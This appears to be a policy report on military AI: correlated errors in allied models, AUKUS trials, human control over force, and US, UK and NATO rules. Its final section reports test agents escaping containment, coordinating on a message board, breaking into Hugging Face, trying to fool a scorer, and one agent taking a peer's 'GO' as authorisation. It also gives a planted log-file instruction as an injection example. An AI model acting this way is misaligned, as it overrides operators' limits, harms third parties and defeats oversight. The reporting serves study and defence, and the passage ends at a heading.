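If allies adopt the same model, they may no longer catch each other's errors. Suppose an American and a British drone fly over the same ground, and each misses 5% of the tanks there. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the tanks, or 2.5 in 1,000. If both run copies of one model on similar images, they will tend to miss the same tanks, so together they could miss as many as 5%, or 50 in 1,000.

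Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. For two systems that each miss a share *m* of the tanks, with a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses (*r*) | Tanks missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 17 |
| 1 (the same misses) | 50 |

Even a modest correlation between the failures of two checks removes much of the benefit of the second. Developing systems separately does not eliminate that correlation. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because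 some cases were hard for everyone.

The same is true of false alarms. In the earlier example of 147 alerts, an independent second sensor removed nearly all the false ones. A second copy of the same model, given the same images, would have confirmed all 147, and the officer would have seen two confirmations of each.

Sharing can still be the better choice. If each army alone could build a model that misses 10% of tanks, and together they could build one that misses 3%, the shared model is clearly better where only one drone covers an area. Where two drones cover the same area, the separate models would jointly miss as little as 1%, and the shared model up to 3%. A shared model also has more users to notice its faults, and one correction can fix it for everyone. So allies that usually patrol separate areas have good reason to pool their models, as long as they keep a different kind of check,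 such as radar or a separately trained model, for decisions to attack.

### The AUKUS trials since 2023

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have run joint trials of AI since April 2023 under Pillar II of AUKUS, their 2021 security pact. The pact is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II, its second part, covers other technologies.

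| Date and place | What the partners tested | What they exchanged or retrained |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, Salisbury Plain, England | Drones that find and track military vehicles | Models retrained in flight, then passed between the three countries |
| Late 2023, South Australia | British and US ground robots under electronic, laser and GPS attack | No exchange of models announced |
| February–March 2024, United States | Drones from all three countries finding targets for simulated strikes | A joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the drones |
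| July 2025, Australia | Air, land and sea systems against a mock amphibious landing, and submarine-detection software on an Australian P-8A aircraft | Jointly developed algorithms analysed data from the partners' sonar buoys |
| March 2026, Salisbury Plain | Swarms of up to six drones searching woodland | Models retrained in the field and passed between partners |

The first AUKUS trial involved more than 70 people, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The teams developed joint models, flew them on different national drones and updated the models with new targets. The vehicles in the trial included a British Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and one former Eastern Bloc BMP armoured vehicle. A model trained on only one BMP can learn that vehicle's paint and dents rather than the features BMPs share.

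The South Australian trial came closest to a stress test. It aimed to find and fix vulnerabilities in robotic vehicles, according to Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. Australian teams electronically attacked the British and American vehicles as these carried out missions such as scouting a route. The vehicles were unarmed, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). In December 2023, Dstl (2023) also announced that British algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time.

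The 2024 trial was part of Project Convergence, a US-led exercise. Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports "significant improvements" since April 2023 but gives no figures. Later exercises continued the work at sea. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, in October 2024 operators in the United States remotely controlled vehicles off Australia, and operators in Australia controlled vehicles off the United States. In late 2025 more than 200 people tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast, and in July 2026 the partners tested undersea vehicles in Hawaii.

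In the 2026 swarm trial, the drones divided up an area, scanned it and sent images back to the operators. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says that repeated rounds of identification and confirmation improved the models' ability to spot targets in difficult woodland, despite near-constant rain. Some of that gain may be specific to the site, because a model that keeps learning from the same woods will do better there. A stronger test would have used the retrained models in a forest that was not in their training data.

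Hing-Wah Kwok of Australia's defence science agency called the ability to retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly a "force multiplier". The same exchange could spread mistakes just as fast. If an operator wrongly confirms a farm vehicle as a target, the model may learn the mistake, and two other armies may receive that model within hours.

When a drone's model is retrained in flight, the partners' approval of a particular version no longer covers it. They could instead approve the update procedure, which would run automatic tests on a fixed set of images and return the drone to its old model if the new one fails. The British defence ministry says the 2023 teams applied test and evaluation processes, but does not say what tests a retrained model had to pass before it went to a partner.

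The partners do not appear to have published detection rates, false-alarm rates or numbers of trials. They have a good reason to keep exact miss rates secret, but they could still publish how many independent trials they ran, in what conditions, and whether the people who scored the models were independent of those who built them.

### Which assurances buyers ask for

Many states buy military AI that they had no part in testing. In 2025, before the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held five regional consultations to study what such buyers want. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that delegates and other experts played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three systems: electronic-warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones (sea vehicles in the Asia-Pacific session) and a system to support commanders'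 decisions, including decisions to use force.

Participants chose from ten measures:

- regular legal reviews
- regular performance reviews
- audits by an independent third party
- full control of maintenance
- full control of decommissioning
- access to all pre-deployment information, including training data and test protocols
- digital forensics, to reconstruct what happened after an incident
- the supplier's responsibility for consistent reliability
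- disclosure of vulnerabilities that the supplier finds after the sale
- a backdoor through which the supplier could monitor the system for vulnerabilities

Each person voted for three measures per system. Because attendance varied, UNIDIR converted the votes into shares of each region's total. For the decision-support system, seven of the measures received these shares (in per cent):

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
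|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Consistent reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Pre-deployment information | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Digital forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Control of maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Third-party audits | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |

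Support for legal reviews was between 16% and 19% in every region. For the drone swarm, participants cared more about behaviour in use, and consistent reliability ranked first in four of the five regions. The backdoor never received more than 4.5% of a region's votes for any system.

Some of the report's general statements don't match its figures for decision support in Europe and North America. Afina writes that third-party audits received low shares across regions and technologies, but they received 16% there, more than pre-deployment information, disclosure or control of maintenance. She also describes access to pre-deployment information as a consistently high priority for decision support, but it received only 3% there.

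The samples were also small. The Latin American shares are all multiples of about 4%, which suggests 24 to 27 votes per system, cast by eight or nine people. One vote could therefore move a result by about four percentage points. Afina cautions that the results indicate priorities and do not represent regional positions.

The discussions explain some of the differences. In West Asia and the Middle East, several participants linked their wish to control maintenance to the large role of government research agencies in the region. Many who wanted a complete handover admitted that their countries lacked the staff to maintain advanced systems. Participants recognised that outside auditors could supply expertise but worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the auditors, or giving the job to another government body or parliament.

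These worries matter for shared testing because an ally's test centre is also an outside auditor to the buyer. Participants elsewhere in the consultations wanted states to run, or at least approve, the testing of foreign purchases, and noted that many developing countries could not afford some of the proposed measures. Even rich buyers would be short of time. At 50 independent trials a day, 3,000 trials would take the exercise's entire two months, leaving no time for retesting.

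### Ukrainian battlefield data in British systems

Britain's 2026 agreement with Ukraine is an example of one country relying on another's data. The UK government says Britain will be the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs database. It draws on thousands of cameras and sensors, which have captured millions of objects. The government promises that British researchers will be able to "plug and play".

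The Ukrainian data should be excellent for some purposes. They show real Russian equipment under smoke, mud and camouflage, filmed by the kind of cheap cameras that soldiers use. British exercises with a few hired vehicles cannot reproduce those conditions. Even if Britain never trained a model on the images, it could use them to identify detectors that do well on Salisbury Plain but badly on Ukrainian video, and so aren't ready for a war like Ukraine's.

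A high score on Ukrainian images is weak evidence of how well a model would handle images of ships, deserts, Arctic snow or Chinese vehicles. It may also overstate how well the model would do in a city, where targets are much rarer.

The number of images can also overstate how much evidence the database provides. If 1,000 frames show one tank, a million frames may show only 1,000 tanks, so millions of labelled objects may provide far fewer independent trials. The database also leaves out objects that its sensors missed. A gun that nobody spotted has no label, so a model trained and tested on these labels could miss the same things as the people and software that made them. The images also go out of date as both armies adapt.

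Before relying on a model trained on Ukrainian footage, Britain could measure how well it works elsewhere. Researchers could train a model on footage from one region and season of Ukraine, then test it on other regions, seasons and types of camera. If accuracy already falls sharply within Ukraine, it will probably fall further outside it. They could then test the model on British footage. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a trial that collected data for developing and validating algorithms, which might provide some of this footage. Adding a few hundred British images to the training and measuring how much accuracy returns would show how much data Britain still has to collect.

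The fibre-optic pilot at a British base needs a separate test. Soldiers could stage 300 break-ins at different hours and in different weather. If the system detected all of them, the ministry could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of such attempts. The false alarm rate is easier to measure. The base could run the system for several months and count how often guards respond to an alarm and find no intruder.

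## Human control over the use of force

When an army approves a reconnaissance drone on condition that an operator checks what the drone marks, the army relies on the operator to catch the errors that remain after testing. Commanders who use Maven rely on their officers in the same way. A "reject" button alone does not give those officers enough control, because a person can approve every action and still have little influence over what happens.

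### Four conditions of control

A person controls a use of force only if four conditions hold:

- The person understands the system and the situation. An officer should know when the software tends to fail, and should have some evidence about the target besides the software's label.
- The person has time to judge. This includes time to ask for more evidence if the first look is unclear.
- The person can refuse or stop the attack. An officer who must justify every rejection but no approval has this power mainly on paper.
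- The person answers for the result. Investigators must be able to establish afterwards who decided, and on what information.

Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. A sailor with his hand on an automatic gun's off switch can stop it, but if the screen shows only a dot labelled "missile", he cannot tell when he should.

Accountability depends on the other three conditions. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an "accountability gap", in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. For example, an officer under orders to clear a list of targets by morning might approve a wrong one after a glance. The law may hold the officer responsible, although much of the moral responsibility lies with whoever set the deadline. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple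 zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### How approval becomes nominal

If software nominates 1,000 targets and an officer spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes under six hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 167 hours.

| Time per target | Staff time for 340 targets | Staff time for 1,000 targets | Officers needed to review 1,000 in one eight-hour shift |
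|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 hours | 6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 11 hours | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 57 hours | 167 hours | 21 |
| 1 hour | 340 hours | 1,000 hours | 125 |

In 20 seconds an officer can read a label and look at an image, but cannot find out when anyone last checked the label. Ten minutes might be enough to compare images from several years.

Twenty-one officers is not many for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day, so a very short review usually results from decisions about staffing and pace. In practice, more reviewers would be needed, because lawyers and commanders also review targets and few people can interpret imagery or know the local language. But software can nominate targets faster than a headquarters can add reviewers. If it nominated 3,000 in a day, the same 21 officers would have just over three minutes for each.

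The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to armed groups, and early in the war had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the marks were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender could have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

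Israel denies this account. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the army told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army also said its analysts must examine each target independently.

The army's denial was about what Lavender is and what the rules require, so the army could be right about its rules and the officers about what they did in practice. Six people inside the system gave broadly consistent accounts, but they were anonymous, and people who speak to reporters may not be typical. Records of how long each review took would be better evidence, but Israel does not appear to have published any.

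An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American site on military strategy, distinguishes nominal review from informed control and adds that militaries report little about how well keeping a human in the loop works.

### Automation bias

More time helps only if people use it to check the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without adequate checking, can persist even when nobody is in a hurry.

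Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After answering, some saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

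People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and descriptions of the adviser as competent also affected how often people switched answers. The result for people with a little knowledge is worrying for armed forces, because a short course could turn sceptical recruits into overconfident users. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer.

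In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues set up a task closer to a strike decision. Participants saw a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, decided whether a marked figure was an enemy and whether to fire, then heard a robot's randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, most participants reversed their decisions, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Most participants were students or online volunteers, so soldiers might resist bad advice better.

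A trial with doctors suggests that expertise may not be enough to catch AI errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases. All were free to use or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. The finding still applies to newer models because it concerns how people respond to a confident wrong answer. Newer models make fewer errors, but people who rarely see an error may also check less.

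Most research with serving personnel consists of attitude surveys. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed American officers and found that human oversight increased their trust in AI-enabled weapons. Their preference for oversight is reassuring, but the survey does not show whether an officer reviewing the 400th target of a shift would notice that it was wrong.

Armed forces could measure how well officers check the software's targeting recommendations. Airport security agencies project fake weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage and record how often screeners notice them. A targeting staff could put known errors into its lists, with a safeguard to remove them before anyone fired. The share of errors that officers caught would show how effective their review was. If they caught only one in ten, their approval would be close to nominal, however many people had signed. Headquarters could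 also hide the software's recommendation until an officer had recorded an independent judgement, though this would take longer.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows the danger of people supervising a fast system they have learned to trust. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board.

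On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's friend-or-foe identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

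US forces then kept their launchers on standby, which added a human step before firing. On 2 April another battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The supposed missile was an American F/A-18 fighter, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The extra step gave no protection because the officer did not know which mode the system was in.

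The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance and published a summary in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries, while the system had engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles only nine times. The board reasoned that with possibly millions of encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft, even a very rare misclassification was likely to kill someone. This is the same base-rate problem that arises with alerts, with friendly aircraft as the harmless objects.

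In 2003 the Patriot crews could formally refuse to fire, but they understood too little about the software or the airspace to know when to do so. Newer radars and identification equipment may have made the same errors less likely, but the equipment alone does not enable operators to judge when the information on their screens might be wrong.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

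The New York Times published its investigation of the strike in August, and Hindustan Times summarises the evidence. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas that could reach an operator. Two contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that hobbyists can buy for about $250. The computers' memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code specifying which objects the software had learned to attack. The drones were probably targeting propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

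The specialists work for one side in the war, but others could examine the physical evidence, namely the missing antennas and the stored code. That evidence is stronger for the claim that no operator guided the drone at the end than for any claim about exactly which object the software had selected.

Russian operators launched the drones, chose the petrol station and loaded software trained to find certain objects. The software then chose which object to hit and when. News reports such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describe the drone as fully autonomous, and War on the Rocks goes too far in referring to a weapon with no human involvement. Whether a petrol station beside homes was a lawful target is a question for the people who sent the drones there, and it would arise with any weapon.

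The deaths also may not have come from a recognition error. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get around a building near the station. A pilot watching the video might have steered away or called off the attack, although piloted drones hit buildings too. Here, nobody could see the situation or stop the attack once the drone was on its way.

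### What each phrase permits

"Meaningful human control" is one of the two main phrases that governments and campaigners use for the human role. It became common after 2013, when the British organisation Article 36 proposed it as a requirement for every individual attack. Campaigners for a treaty and many governments have adopted it, but it has no agreed definition. Most versions resemble the four conditions, which include an informed person who can intervene in time.

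The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Biden administration revised it in 2023.

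Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the Pentagon's directive explains what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. American officials have answered that no single level could suit every weapon, since a missile interceptor and a bomber need different things from their operators. That is a reasonable defence of flexible wording, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell when the Pentagon has breached its own rule. The term "meaningful human control" has a similar problem, though campaigners intend it as a minimum that a commander could not lower to suit the mission.

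The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Task & Purpose's *the Pentagon plans for AI’s increased role in warfare* reports that Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, explained when the 2023 version came out that the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon.

#### A drone that loses its link

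A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to reach an armoured vehicle 500 metres away. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds after the pilot locks the drone onto the vehicle, nobody can call the drone off during the last eight.

The directive classes this drone as semi-autonomous because it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, lists "fire and forget" missiles among the directive's examples of semi-autonomous weapons. Most supporters of meaningful human control would probably accept the drone too, because the pilot saw the vehicle and had time to judge, and an artillery crew cannot recall a shell in flight either. If a school bus pulls up beside the vehicle during those eight seconds, nobody can intervene, which is a reason to keep the time without a link short and to avoid such attacks near civilians.

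If the software loses the vehicle in smoke and locks onto another, no person has selected the new target, so the drone has become an autonomous weapon in practice. The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that a lost link could not cause this. A designer can meet that requirement by making the drone abort whenever it loses both the link and the original target.

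#### Missile defence without time for approval

Suppose a ship has 15 seconds to stop several incoming missiles, too little time for a sailor to approve each interceptor. In such cases, the directive allows an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, meaning one with a human on the loop. The 2023 version also exempts some of these defensive weapons from senior review, including, according to Breaking Defense, systems that protect unmanned vehicles and fire only at equipment.

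Meaningful human control can also accommodate this case if people make their judgement earlier, by deciding when to switch the system on, which part of the sky it covers and which kinds of object it may attack. They can also switch it off. The case is easier because missiles carry no passengers. But the Patriot crews also had an override, so a ship's officers would need a good picture of nearby aircraft and practice at stopping the system before either phrase meant much.

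#### Where the answers diverge

The two phrases lead to different decisions when no person selects the specific target, or when a person approves a target without really judging it.

| Case | Under the US directive | Under meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its link after a pilot has chosen the vehicle | Allowed as a semi-autonomous weapon | Usually accepted |
| Missile defence fires without approval of each shot | Allowed with an operator who can override it | Usually accepted for a limited area and time |
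| A drone with no link searches an area for tanks | Possible after senior review | Rejected by many campaigners |
| An officer approves software's nomination in 20 seconds | Probably outside the directive | Rejected, because the approval is not informed |

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position on the searching drone. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It wants other autonomous weapons to be limited in their targets, area and duration, and used only where no civilians are present. A search for tanks in an empty desert might meet those limits, but the attack on the petrol station would not.

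On a plain reading, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* does not cover the 20-second approval, because Maven only recommends targets and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, along with cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update.

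### The argument for relaxing human approval

Those who want to relax human approval cite jamming, speed and the conduct of adversaries. They also assume that the software is reliable enough, but they state this less often.

Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many piloted drones fail before they reach their targets. A drone that flies without a radio link avoids this and does not reveal its operator's location. Jamming also makes it impossible for an operator to approve a strike, and Ukrainian drones increasingly select targets themselves when it prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

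Radio jamming is a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack that a pilot has started, but a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target. Pilots can avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cables, and planners can give a drone the coordinates of a fixed target in advance. Neither method helps much against a tank moving far behind the front, where a cable may not reach. The argument from jamming does hold for such targets, and the case for autonomy is strongest where no civilians are present.

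Ukraine's practice shows how human control over the use of force can narrow. Its defence ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and that a human decides to use the technology. In its September tests, however, each drone had to detect a moving vehicle and lock onto it from at least 500 metres away, then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A person who only decides to use the technology has less control than one who selects the vehicle.

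How much time people have to review a strike depends on the target. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Incoming missiles plainly move too fast for human review. There is usually time to review strikes on buildings, because a headquarters will still be there tomorrow, and a school next to a naval base had been there for ten years. Mobile launchers fall between these cases because they may disappear within minutes. An army could require full review for fixed targets, faster review for mobile ones and only supervision for incoming fire, instead of relaxing the rule for all three.

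One argument for loosening human control is that adversaries will not wait. A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", and the strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests this is at least partly true of Russia. But a state keeps its legal duties whatever methods its enemy uses, and fast weapons that miss give it little advantage. The argument is strongest when an enemy's autonomous weapons shorten the time to react, as when a swarm attacks a ship, and there it becomes the argument about speed. Autonomous weapons also risk friendly fire. In June Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how a new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from harming American troops, and warned that incidents could lead other countries to restrict US bases or overflights.

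Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but says people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). While armed forces keep their error rates secret, the published evidence is not enough to justify that confidence.

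If officers already approve targets in 20 seconds, removing them may reduce accuracy very little, as supporters of relaxing approval could argue. But those officers could object if the software fails badly, and responsibility is harder to trace without them. The research on automation bias supports longer reviews and measuring how often reviewers catch errors at least as well as it supports abandoning review. The case for relaxing approval is therefore good for incoming missiles and for attacks that a pilot has already started, arguable for military vehicles in areas without civilians, and poor for lists of fixed targets.

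### Changes in American, British and NATO policy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command and keeps commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition covers stopping a system but does not require anyone to judge a target before the attack.

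The 90 days ended on 3 September. In October Hindustan Times still described the directive's existing definition as the one the US military uses, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. Until it does, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy, though a partial one. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews.

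The targeting doctrine foresees a shift towards systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and leaves commanders responsible whatever tools they use. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That answer covers present systems and does not rule out such a shift.

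Monitoring is already a weak point. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review in which the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to generalise from. But the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon told the reviewers it was unlikely to fill the rest.

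Meanwhile, the Pentagon is investing in more autonomy. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July.

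Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI uses a third phrase, rejecting weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In June 2026 Semafor reported that defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. The government does not appear to have announced a decision. It has since agreed an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States that aims to help their forces operate together, which may increase the pressure to adopt similar rules.

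Other NATO members are also debating whether to relax such limits, according to Semafor. The alliance's 2021 principles for using AI require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not require a person to approve each target, and each member sets its own rules on the use of force. Two allies could therefore fly the same drone in one operation under different rules about who chooses its targets, and their commanders would have to agree before the mission on which rules applied.

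## AI agents that exceed their authority, and systems corrupted by an attacker

Human control can also fail when a system exceeds the authority its operators gave it. The risk is greatest with AI agents, because they take many steps between human instructions, and some of those steps change real networks.

An agent's authority is what its operators permit it to do. Its access, which is what its passwords and network connections make possible, is often wider. A supply clerk's agent might have authority to read one database but hold a password that opens 20. No technical barrier would then stop it from opening the other 19.

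Suppose a headquarters tells an agent to repair a slow logistics database. The agent could exceed its authority for three different reasons:

- The operator specifies the task badly. Told only to restore normal speed by 06:00, the agent shuts down another unit's searches, because nobody ruled that out.
- The model pursues the task past limits that the operator made clear. Told to work on one server, the agent fails there and logs into another.
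- An adversary corrupts the data or instructions. Someone has planted a sentence in a log file telling the agent to copy the database elsewhere, and it does.

Clearer instructions would prevent the first failure but not the other two, and investigators may not know at first which cause they are dealing with. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST (the standards institute), CISA (the cyber defence agency) and the NSA (the signals intelligence agency), published a guide to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. In Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي* (2026), an expert at the security firm BeyondTrust objects that during an incident investigators have the agent's credentials and a log of its actions, but usually don't know why it acted.

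### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, exchanged messages on an improvised board and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

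OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at the company's premises. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5% (Greenblatt, 2026).

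OpenAI limited the outside review to that one week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreement also excluded the extent of the intrusion and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards from the review. METR took no payment for the work. The number of agents involved therefore has independent support, but the account of what went wrong inside OpenAI comes mainly from the company and its advisers.

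Part of the cause was a badly designed test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But many agents kept attacking even after they had found the answer by cheating. They had read about the test online and reasoned that the scorer would reject answers found by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were found, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

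One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although its peer had no right to authorise it. Some agents refused to take part.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious these signs were.

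OpenAI has since quarantined the main model and paused some training. It has also required automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because OpenAI made them after the event, when it knew what to look for. Even so, a hundredfold difference suggests that an agent's configuration can matter as much as the model inside it.

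### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

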